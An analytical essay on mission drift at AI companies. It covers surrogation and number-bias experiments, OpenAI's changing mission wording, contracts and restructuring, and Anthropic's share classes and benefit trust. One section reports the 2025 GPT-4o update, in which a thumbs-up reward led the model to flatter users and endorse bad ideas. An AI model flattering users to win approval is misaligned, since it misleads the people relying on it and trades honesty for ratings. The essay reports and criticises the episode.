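Gaming and surrogation may be stages of the same process. The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found that people who earned a bonus on one measure favored it in their decisions, and that those who did so then came to overestimate the measure's influence on the real outcome. This may be because people find it uncomfortable to act against their beliefs, and changing a belief can be easier than giving up the bonus.

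An executive could follow the same path at an AI company. She might accept a large grant of shares while privately doubting that revenue is strong evidence of public benefit. After five years of making decisions that raise revenue, she might sincerely believe it is the best evidence. An interviewer would then find no hypocrisy. The answer to Kerr's question of whether leaders misjudge their rewards or secretly want what they get might therefore change over time.

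Bentley also tested a simple remedy, letting people explain their decisions in words. SF Magazine reports that this can reduce the distortion and can guide efforts to keep employees from mistaking the measure for reality. A board could ask for a written explanation of each major release, including how it serves the mission. The explanation would have to influence the decision, though, because a team could also make a choice for commercial reasons and write a justification afterwards.

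### Choosing the strategy and changing the measures

In another experiment, reported in *Strategy Selection* (2013), Choi and colleagues tested whether managers surrogate less when they help set the strategy. Managers who chose the strategy did surrogate less. The researchers were surprised to find no such benefit when managers deliberated about the strategy without choosing it.

This result is discouraging for a company that hopes to preserve its mission through discussion. Founders choose a mission, but most employees join later and can at best talk about it. A staff meeting on what "benefit" means would resemble the deliberation that had no detectable effect. Letting a team decide which part of the mission to work on might help more, since the team would then have made a real choice.

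Another approach is to let managers change the measures. In the experiment in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), managers made investment decisions about new products under a flexible or inflexible measurement system, in a stable or fast-changing business environment. Flexibility reduced surrogation when the environment changed quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another.

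UNSW Business School's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* explains that having to ask whether a measure still fits reminds people that it is not the goal. Its example is a carmaker that judges innovation by the number of new features in each model. If managers notice that customers now care more about service after the sale, a flexible system lets them add a measure of that. The piece also describes a mining company that earns a high sustainability rating from an outside agency and concludes that its strategy has worked, although it has brought local communities no lasting benefit. An AI company with a good score on an outside safety index could make the same mistake.

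AI development changes quickly, so the conditions under which flexibility helped seem to apply. But a manager who can change her measures can also choose ones that make her look good, and the experiment did not test what happens over several years when careers depend on the results.

### What surrogation can explain about AI companies

In all of these experiments, the measure was supposed to stand for the goal. Revenue stands for an AI company's mission only for people who believe the two go together, as Anthropic's founders did. Those people are in serious danger of surrogation. They can start by treating revenue as evidence that customers find the product useful, and later stop asking whether a product that is useful to customers is also good for humanity.

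Other people see revenue and the mission as separate or even conflicting aims. A safety researcher who thinks her company is releasing models too fast is unlikely to confuse its sales with its mission. If the company still drifts toward commercial goals, the cause is more likely to be pay, investor pressure or the way her colleagues compare the two aims.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related process called "value capture". A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually in numbers, and the simpler version takes over her reasoning. For example, someone might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring mainly about steps. Nguyen acknowledges that simple values are attractive because they clarify what to do next and make it easy to explain one's success to others.

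Surrogation is usually a mistake about the facts, whereas value capture changes what someone wants. A manager who has mistaken a measure for the goal has a reason to stop relying on it once she learns that it no longer tracks the goal. Someone whose values have changed may learn the same thing and not mind. Better information would therefore do less to reverse value capture than to reverse surrogation. Nguyen's account of value capture is philosophical, and testing it in an AI company would require asking employees when they join what they would give up for the mission, then asking them again years later.

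### When only one side has a number

The experiments closest to the argument present two things that people care about separately and give a number for only one of them. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues ran 21 such experiments with about 23,000 participants for *Does counting change what counts?* (2024), and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust their predictions to fit the results.

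In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and was rated 3 out of 5, while Hotel Luxe cost $400 and was rated 5. Half of the participants saw the price as a number and the rating as a row of stars. The other half saw the rating as a number and the price as a row of cash symbols. Only 33.0% chose the more expensive hotel when the price was a number, compared with 51.6% when the rating was a number.

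The other experiments had the same design. The table shows the share of people who chose an option when the number described either its strong point or its weak point.

| Decision | Participants | Option | Number for strong point | Number for weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | Higher rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | Better management grade, worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
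| Conference site | 1,000 | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Promotion | 1,000 | More likely to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Hiring for a paid task | 1,000 | Better at a maths game, worse at an angles game | 66.5% | 54.5% |

Across the two versions of each experiment, people chose the option that was better on the attribute given as a number an average of 56% to 61% of the time. This is a modest bias, since 50% would mean that numbers had no effect. Most participants would presumably have made the same choice in either version, and in the intern and conference experiments the same option was more popular in both.

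Another 1,000 participants in the promotion experiment saw both qualities in the same form. The employee who was more likely to advance was chosen by 32.7% of participants when both qualities were in words and 27.9% when both were in numbers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share rose to 44.2% when only advancement was given as a number, and fell to 21.8% when only retention was. People therefore made similar choices with words and with numbers, but mixing the two changed their choices.

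### Why the number wins

Chang and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the effect. One was that numbers are more familiar than symbols, but the effect also appeared with school grades, which participants knew both as letters and as percentages. Another was that words are ambiguous, but the effect also appeared in the conference experiment, where participants had a key showing that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3.

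Another possibility is that people take a number as a hint that someone considers that quality important. To check this, the researchers asked people choosing a restaurant whether its cost or the travel time mattered more. About three-quarters said cost, whichever of the two was given as a number. People also recalled numbers slightly better than pictures (93.3% against 91.7%), but this difference did not explain their choices either.

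The researchers attribute the bias to numbers being easier to compare. It is easy to see that $400 is four times $100, but harder to say how much better "excellent" is than "moderate". In an experiment on public works projects, they made the numbers harder to compare by replacing scores such as 25/100 and 75/100 with the equivalent fractions 23/92 and 51/68. The bias weakened, as it should if ease of comparison causes it.

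People who felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to the bias, while skill with numbers made no difference. Engineers and finance staff at AI companies are presumably more comfortable with numbers than most people, so they may be especially prone to it.

The bias also appeared when real money was involved. In the hiring experiment, participants chose a worker and earned 5 cents for every trivia question that worker answered correctly. The maths score predicted trivia performance better than the angles score did, so people who saw the angles score as a number tended to choose worse workers and earned 6% less. In another experiment, 701 people at two universities and a storefront laboratory in Chicago chose which of two environmental charities would receive a dollar, and they too favoured the charity that did better on the measure shown as a number.

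The hiring result is good evidence that decisions can tilt "even when nobody intends it". If those participants had been acting out of greed, they would have favored the worker who earned them the most, but their bias cost them money.

### From a hotel to a model release

Suppose an AI company's leaders must decide whether to release a model now or test it for another two months. They read a memo with a forecast of $400 million in extra revenue from an early release and a description of the safety margin as "moderate". If the bias works the same way here, some people who would otherwise have voted to wait will vote to release. Out of 100 such decisions with evenly matched sides, perhaps 56 to 61 would favor release instead of 50. The bias would make little difference where one side was clearly stronger.

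The promotion experiment suggests correcting this by presenting both sides in the same form. The memo could estimate the safety margin numerically, or it could describe the expected revenue as "large" and put the exact figure in an appendix. Using words for both avoids inventing a number for something nobody knows how to count, although finance staff might fairly object that it withholds information they have.

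The experiments differ from an AI company's situation, however, because their numbers and words contained roughly the same information. A conference site could be clearly rated "excellent", but "benefit humanity" has no such rating in numbers or words. Earlier psychological research found that people can judge a quality more easily when they see the options side by side, know the range of possible values, or have a natural sense of it, as they do with temperature. Chang and colleagues kept these conditions equal for both sides of each choice. Nobody knows what a good or bad year of benefit to humanity looks like, which puts the mission at a further disadvantage, so the tilt toward revenue could be larger than in the experiments.

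The effect could also be smaller. Chang and colleagues note that the story of a single victim moves people more than statistics about many, so a mission can have an emotional force that a revenue forecast lacks. People who treat safety as a fixed limit might also be less affected. To find out which effect is stronger, an experiment would have to include both a vague moral aim and a commercial figure.

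The hotel and hiring experiments involved separate people making separate choices, so they don't show how the bias would affect decisions within a company. A committee might correct the bias if one member's job is to argue for the mission, or make it worse if everyone has to defend their view with figures. Small biases can also add up over hundreds of decisions, especially if each early release makes the next one seem normal.

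### Vague goals in real organisations

In work published in 2005, the public administration scholars Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey studied goal ambiguity in US federal agencies. They measured several kinds of ambiguity, including how hard it is to judge an agency's results objectively and how many priorities it has competing with each other. Agencies with more of these kinds of ambiguity tended to score lower on productivity and work quality.

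Poor performance doesn't prove mission drift, though, because an agency can be slow and wasteful while still trying to do what it was set up to do. The finding fits Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole's prediction that officials make less effort when their mission is fuzzy. But most federal agencies have no sales or share price to drift toward, so the study can't show whether a measurable commercial goal would take over.

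Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim studied companies, which have measurable commercial goals, using about 500,000 survey responses from workers at American firms. A strong sense of purpose among employees did not by itself predict financial performance. Companies did better in later years when employees reported both a strong purpose and clarity from management. This link depended on the views of middle managers and professional staff, not those of senior executives.

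This gives only limited support for a clearer mission, because the outcome was financial. A company might do well because its staff clearly understand its social purpose or because they clearly understand that it wants to make money. Clear management also doesn't require a precise mission statement or follow from one. For example, a chief executive can give clear instructions every week under a mission as broad as OpenAI's.

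Research on mission statements often has the same problem. Sebastian Desmidt and colleagues combined two decades of studies and found a small positive link between mission statements and financial performance. But by that measure, a company that abandoned its mission and became more profitable would count as a success. To test the argument about drift, researchers would need to compare what organisations did with what they had promised, and record how vague the promise was before the drift began.

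### Whether vagueness is a cause or a symptom

Even if vague missions and drift often occurred together, vagueness might not be the cause. Some organisations have vague goals because their work is hard to measure. A road agency can promise to resurface 500 miles of road, but a foreign ministry can't sensibly set a similar target for preventing wars. If such organisations drift more often, the difficulty of measuring their results could explain both the drift and the vague wording.

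An AI company's mission may be vague for both reasons. The company could make "responsible" much more specific by listing the tests it will run before each release, but "the long-term benefit of humanity" would be hard to specify even for a company that sincerely wanted to.

The move toward commercial goals could also be the cause of vague mission statements. A company that has already moved into commercial work has a reason to loosen its mission so that the new work fits. Or the same leaders might choose both the vague wording and the commercial strategy because they want freedom to act. Comparing today's mission statements with today's conduct would not distinguish between these possibilities. A better study would follow organisations in the same line of work, with similar needs for money, from the time they adopted their missions.

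Vague goals may also have benefits that a study of drift would miss. Eric Eisenberg, a communication scholar, argued in 1984 that ambiguity can help an organisation because people who interpret a goal differently can still work toward it together. At an AI company, this works until people have to decide on a release date. If those who want to wait are regularly overruled, the ambiguity may have kept them working for a goal they don't share.

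The experiment on flexible measurement shows an advantage in letting managers change their measures. That is a reason not to fix measures permanently, but it is not a reason for a vague mission. A manager who wants to replace a bad measure still needs some idea of what it was supposed to measure.

### How well the premises hold up

Studies of individual choices give good support to the premise that organisations steer by what they can measure. They use large samples and cover a variety of decisions, some involving real money. The evidence is weaker for whole organisations, where a board, a budget or a determined founder can counteract or strengthen the bias toward what is measurable.

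Experiments on hotels and interns can't confirm the premises about which measures AI companies have. But they suggest that agreement on a measure may matter less than it seems, since people favoured a number even when they had a key that translated it into words. A company could therefore underweight a mission measure that everyone accepts if it reports that measure in a paragraph and revenue in a chart.

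It is plausible that decisions tilt toward commercial results without anyone intending it, but this is largely untested. The hiring experiment shows an unintended tilt toward numbers, but it did not involve a mission. The narrower version of the argument requires comparing drift under vague and measurable missions in organisations that face the same financial pressure, and none of the studies described here does this.

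Pay may also matter more than measurement. The bonus in Akinyele's experiment shifted choices by about one standard deviation, while most of the effects that Chang and colleagues report are between 0.25 and 0.4 units on a comparable scale for percentages. The comparison is rough because the scales are not identical and 80 online workers are a small sample. But if the same pattern holds for AI companies, changing what executives earn for revenue growth would protect the mission more than finding a way to measure it.

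## Did OpenAI's mission give way to commercial targets?

OpenAI has moved a long way from the mission it reported to the US tax authorities in 2016, which promised openness and freedom from any need to make money. Its present mission rules out so little that a departure from it is much harder to show. Metrics have influenced several of OpenAI's decisions, including a reported definition of AGI in terms of profit and the release of a model that flattered its users. But the need for capital and the power of investors and staff explain the company's main changes of direction at least as well as vague wording does.

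### The wording in the tax filings

American nonprofits briefly describe their mission in a yearly return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Willison (2026) notes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the wording has some legal weight, because the IRS can use the description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. He collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 and recorded each change.

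| Form for | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2018 | Removed the promise to share plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | Removed "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; now aimed to develop and deploy safe AI itself |
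| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence, without "safely" or the phrase about financial return |

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but among the texts she reprints, only those for 2022 and 2023 include it, though the older forms mention "safe AI technology". OpenAI added "safely" in its form for 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, so its wording became more cautious just as the company was becoming more commercial. This is a reason not to infer much about the company's conduct from the wording alone.

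Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, argues that the 2024 deletions "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now puts profits above the safety of its products (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He noticed the change in a form that OpenAI filed in late 2025, around the time it restructured its business. He adds that neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's now mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

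However, the 2024 sentence repeats the formula in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, as Willison (2026) shows in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI therefore used two versions of its mission for several years, and the Charter's mission sentence never included "safely" or anything about financial return. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". The Charter's date weakens Ebrahim's inference about motive, since a sentence from 2018 is poor evidence that OpenAI's motives changed in 2025, but it doesn't answer his point about accountability.

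The change also removed the phrase that was easiest to test, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." An outsider can compare it with a contract that promises investors a return. The phrase was in OpenAI's filings when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took Microsoft's money, and it stayed there for years afterward. A defender could argue that the nonprofit itself still had no need for profit.

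In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) said its "one mission" since December 2015 had been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The 2016 form did not mention AGI, so the claim holds only if the mission is to benefit humanity and everything else in the form was explanation. On that reading, drift is almost impossible to prove. OpenAI has plainly drifted from the 2016 text, because it now seeks returns for investors and keeps the workings of its leading models to itself, but a critic who judged it by the 2024 sentence would have to show that humanity is not benefiting.

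### From AGI to $100 billion, and then to a date

Under OpenAI's first agreement with Microsoft, in 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion and received commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, the central term in its mission. The contract defined AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's Charter does, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). It became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported in May that the jury sided with OpenAI.

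A system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" is hard to recognise, because people can disagree about which work counts and how well the system must do it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had built one. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare this too early, which could have cut Microsoft off from technology it had paid for.

A later agreement, signed in 2023, reportedly tied the definition of AGI to profit. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would count as having AGI only once its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion in total. Willison quotes the report and treats profit as the only requirement. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the systems would also have to outperform humans at most commercially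 valuable work.

The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, since neither company had disclosed the agreement. Evidence from the trial makes The Information's figure more plausible. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion. That is about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft invested. California Insider reports that the target would grow by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. At that rate, it would double in about four years.

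Profit has some merit as a proxy for AGI, because the Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. But a company might earn $100 billion from advertising with a chatbot that cannot do most jobs, or it might build AGI and give it away. The reported test concerned the ability to generate profit, so a free system could still have passed, but someone would have had to estimate what it could have earned.

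The clause also suggests that vagueness does not always favour commerce. Under the vague definition, OpenAI's nonprofit board could end Microsoft's rights when it judged that AGI had arrived. Microsoft stood to gain from a profit test, which took much of that discretion away from the board and put the end of Microsoft's rights far into the future. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

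OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement again in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, but would keep its rights to models and products, including post-AGI models, until 2032. The clause that had once limited what a commercial partner could do with AGI now mainly determined how long some payments and research rights would last.

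Six months later, the payments no longer depended on AGI either. OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. A date is easier to check than a description of ability, a hypothetical profit or an expert verdict, but it is unrelated to whether AGI benefits humanity.

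None of these contracts replaced OpenAI's mission, and the Charter kept its definition of AGI throughout. But when two parties with money at stake had to apply the mission's term "AGI", they looked for a way to measure it and, when that proved awkward, removed the need for the term.

### Daily users and a flattering chatbot

OpenAI also put a measurement ahead of a judgement when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Users soon complained that the updated model praised them excessively and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

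OpenAI explained the mistake that May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree.) During training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, so this reward weakened the influence of another that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the model did well in automated tests and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

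Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that the chosen version had done well partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the model's manner had warned that it was too eager to please. The reporters also wrote that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, messaged staff in October 2025 that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo attached to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

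The GPT-4o case is the closest real parallel to the experiments by Chang and colleagues, in which people gave more weight to information shown as numbers. The favourable evidence about GPT-4o consisted largely of figures, while the main warning was a feeling that testers described in words. But this was not a controlled comparison, and OpenAI's leaders may have had good reason to trust tests on many users over the impressions of a few experts, who could have been wrong.

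The episode is also a clear example of Goodhart's law. Once OpenAI trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, flattery became another way to get them, even if nobody wanted a flattering product. Financial need does not explain the release well, because a few more weeks of testing would probably have cost little revenue.

A more precise mission statement might not have helped. OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, its document on how models should behave. That rule was far more specific than "benefit all of humanity", but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release a model covered sycophancy. After the episode, OpenAI promised to test for it and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. The second promise is arguably more useful because it also covers faults that nobody has built a test for yet.

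The 5% goal is more ambiguous, because OpenAI could reach it by making ChatGPT better at helping people find a doctor or learn algebra. The reported message is worrying because it links the goal to disappointment with a safer model, which gives staff a reason to see safety as an obstacle to growth. The message came only six months after OpenAI had seen how a model could win users' approval by flattering them.

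### Revenue, valuation and the delayed share offering

Investors' expectations have grown quickly. According to Ebrahim, they valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and at over $500 billion by early 2026. *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (AiSeek, 2026) reports a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, when the company raised $122 billion. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that annualized revenue rose 20% between June and July 2026, and revenue from business customers rose 32%.

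In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, citing the Financial Times, that by December OpenAI had cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion and had secured about $11 billion. Anthropic's stock market debut in November had made investors cautious. The debut raised more than $100 billion but valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion first expected.

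OpenAI has also postponed its share offering. It filed confidentially in June 2026, and in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, telling Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment" because of "everything happening with safety", as Estrada reports. By December 1 the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

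OpenAI's delay in going public doesn't show whether safety or finances mattered more, since both were reasons to wait. Dina had already reported in August that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening, which gave OpenAI an ordinary financial reason to wait for better figures. The delay would be evidence that OpenAI's mission can restrain a commercial goal if the company had been ready to go public and waited only for the sake of safety.

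### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI argues that it needs revenue to pursue its mission. In 2019 it said the obvious way to pay for computing power was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Three years later it launched ChatGPT, and critics now allege the kind of goal displacement that OpenAI had predicted.

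The company could reply, perhaps correctly, that licensing would never have paid for what came next and that it learned this only by trying. But the argument that revenue pays for the mission can justify almost any profitable product. It is convincing only with some evidence of how the company spends the proceeds, or an example of a profitable product it rejected as too harmful.

OpenAI can also argue that wide use is a benefit. In its tax filings until 2023, it promised to spread the benefits of AI "as widely and evenly" as possible, and a chatbot with a free version and hundreds of millions of users is a plausible way to spread them widely. On this view, a target for the number of users measures progress on the mission rather than competing with it. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, but did track whether people came back, because this showed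 that they found it useful.

This argument is stronger than the one about revenue, because a person who uses a free service gets something from it even if the company never makes money from her. But a count of returning users does not distinguish between reasons for returning. It includes both a student who has finally understood fractions and a lonely person whom the chatbot keeps calling a genius. It also does not measure harm to people who do not use the product, such as workers who lose their jobs to it.

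In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026, Altman also said that he thought the mission and strong returns were compatible, but that he would put the mission first if they conflicted. Asked what would happen if the shares fell after OpenAI missed its profit targets, he answered, "Then it falls." He also said that OpenAI was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could, as Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*.

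Altman's pay partly supports his position. He holds no shares in OpenAI directly, only a tiny stake through an old investment. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, weak commercial rewards are the right choice for someone who must also look after an unmeasured goal. But Altman now regrets the arrangement, which he thinks has made people trust him less. He also said it "would be closer to true" that he does the job for power than for money. A larger company gives its chief executive more power, so one without shares may still care a great deal about growth.

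His promise will be easier to judge once OpenAI's shares are publicly traded. Outsiders could then look for a decision that cost shareholders money and that OpenAI justified by its mission before it knew how the market would react. The company could make the promise more definite now by naming a product or market it has given up.

### The turn to investors in 2019

The need for capital explains the creation of the for-profit subsidiary better than it explains OpenAI's other changes. According to OpenAI's account of its early years, its leaders realised in 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing power. That July, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that less than $10 billion in hardware might be enough. OpenAI told the court that Musk had pledged $1 billion in donations. He gave $38 million, according to his lawyer's closing argument, as reported in Bloomberg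 Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Even the full pledge would have covered only a tenth of Sutskever's upper figure.

OpenAI was also in a weak position to demand money on its own terms. GeekWire describes internal emails from before the 2019 agreement that show Microsoft's executives were sceptical. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips that train AI models. Microsoft's head of AI research had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough. Executives who doubted that AGI was near had little reason to pay for it without the prospect of a return.

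A shortage of money may not fully explain OpenAI's move toward a for-profit structure. Musk's lawyers quote a private diary in which Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in November 2017 about wanting to turn OpenAI into a for-profit business. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* disputes their use of the diary. If the founders already preferred a for-profit, the shortage may have strengthened that preference.

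A mission that banned outside investors would have prevented OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft if someone had enforced it. But by OpenAI's own estimate, the ban would have left it with too little money to build AGI. It might have become a smaller institute that studied other companies' models, which some critics would have preferred. A precise measure of benefit to humanity would not have supplied any money. The important question in 2019 was therefore whether the mission allowed investors, which a mission can specify without including a measure of success.

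### The failed dismissal of 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

Microsoft had no seat on that board but influenced who would sit on it next. Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed candidates by group text, according to Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety", California Insider reports. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the foundation, said the outgoing board technically appointed the new one.

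The power of staff and investors is enough to explain why Altman's dismissal failed. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but they could not make employees stay. Without its researchers, the company would have been of little use to the mission or to anyone else. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion.

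Still, a clearer mission might have helped most at this point. The employees' letter complained that the board had told managers it "would be consistent with the mission" to let the company collapse. The directors were logically right, because OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity and does not require OpenAI to survive. But the employees could claim to be defending the same mission by saving the company. If the mission had listed acts that would justify removing a chief executive, and Altman had committed one, the board could have cited that act and might have won over some of the staff.

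That possibility is speculative. The board complained about Altman's honesty, and a company can require honesty from its chief executive without mentioning it in its mission. The directors also gave few details at the time, and a clear explanation of what he had concealed might have helped them more than a clearer definition of "benefit".

### The restructuring of 2025

In late 2024, investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit business with no limit on profits, as Ebrahim recounts. Competition added to the pressure, since rivals that could offer ordinary shares found it easier to raise money for computing power. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after agreeing to conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Two months later, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment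 in the company.

The tax form that removed "safely" and the phrase about financial return became public in November 2025, the month after the restructuring. The new wording cannot have caused the restructuring, but the restructuring may have given OpenAI a reason to make the form match its Charter.

The 2025 restructuring also casts doubt on the idea that a precise commitment would have held. Under the old structure, OpenAI limited how much profit its investors could receive and promised anything above that limit to the nonprofit. The limit was a definite sum, written into contracts, that an accountant could have checked. It was probably the most measurable part of OpenAI's effort to put its mission before its investors, and investors made its removal a condition of their funding.

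## Do Anthropic and Google show the same pattern?

The two companies fit the pattern only in part. Google dropped a specific promise not to build AI for weapons, which is the kind of drift the argument predicts. Anthropic's mission is just as vague, but the company has turned down revenue more than once. Some of those refusals may also have been good for business. If vagueness causes drift, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should all drift. But a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, while Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, so Anthropic should drift less than Google if structure matters.

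### How the votes divide at Anthropic

Anthropic filed its offering documents on October 26, 2026, amended them a week later and went public on November 19. In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to help it do this. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the election of the other three, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

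These powers come from special classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
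| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including three directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. This protects the company from impatient investors, but it also makes the mission depend on the founders and the trustees. The founders' special share lapses only when fewer than three of the seven have belonged to their company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public.

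The founders still gain from a rising share price. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of the stock market debut. All seven have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge considerably weakens their commercial incentive, but nothing comparable to the remaining incentive rewards them for succeeding at the mission.

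### How independent the Trust is

The Trust gained its power in stages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains that it could at first elect only one of five directors, with a second and third to follow. By October 2026 it had the right to elect four of seven, but one of its seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, so the Trust's directors had no majority while the seat stayed empty. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

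Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that one of the Trust's seats also has extra approval requirements. If that approval has to come from outside the Trust, the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own.

The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees now choose their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) called the Trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and said trustees hold no shares in the company. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust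 looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

The Trust can also be overruled. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that a large enough majority of stockholders could do so, and that outsiders couldn't assess the danger without knowing how large a majority it would take. Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement, and Mowshowitz concludes from the offering documents that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could achieve something similar in a more orderly way, and those who own shares would have a financial reason to do it.

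A defender could reply that trustees make mistakes too. Fortune (2026) reports on a paper arguing that OpenAI's former directors harmed both the investors and the mission when they dismissed Altman. The company lost leading safety researchers as well as the directors who cared about safety. If that is right, giving more power to the guardians of a mission will not always protect it.

### Who can delay a model

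Under Anthropic's safety policy, Sharma explains, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust must both approve it only when the case for releasing a model relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose much of the risk. A second opinion is sensible in that situation, because competition is then most likely to distort the company's judgement. In other cases, people who are also responsible for revenue make the final decision on safety.

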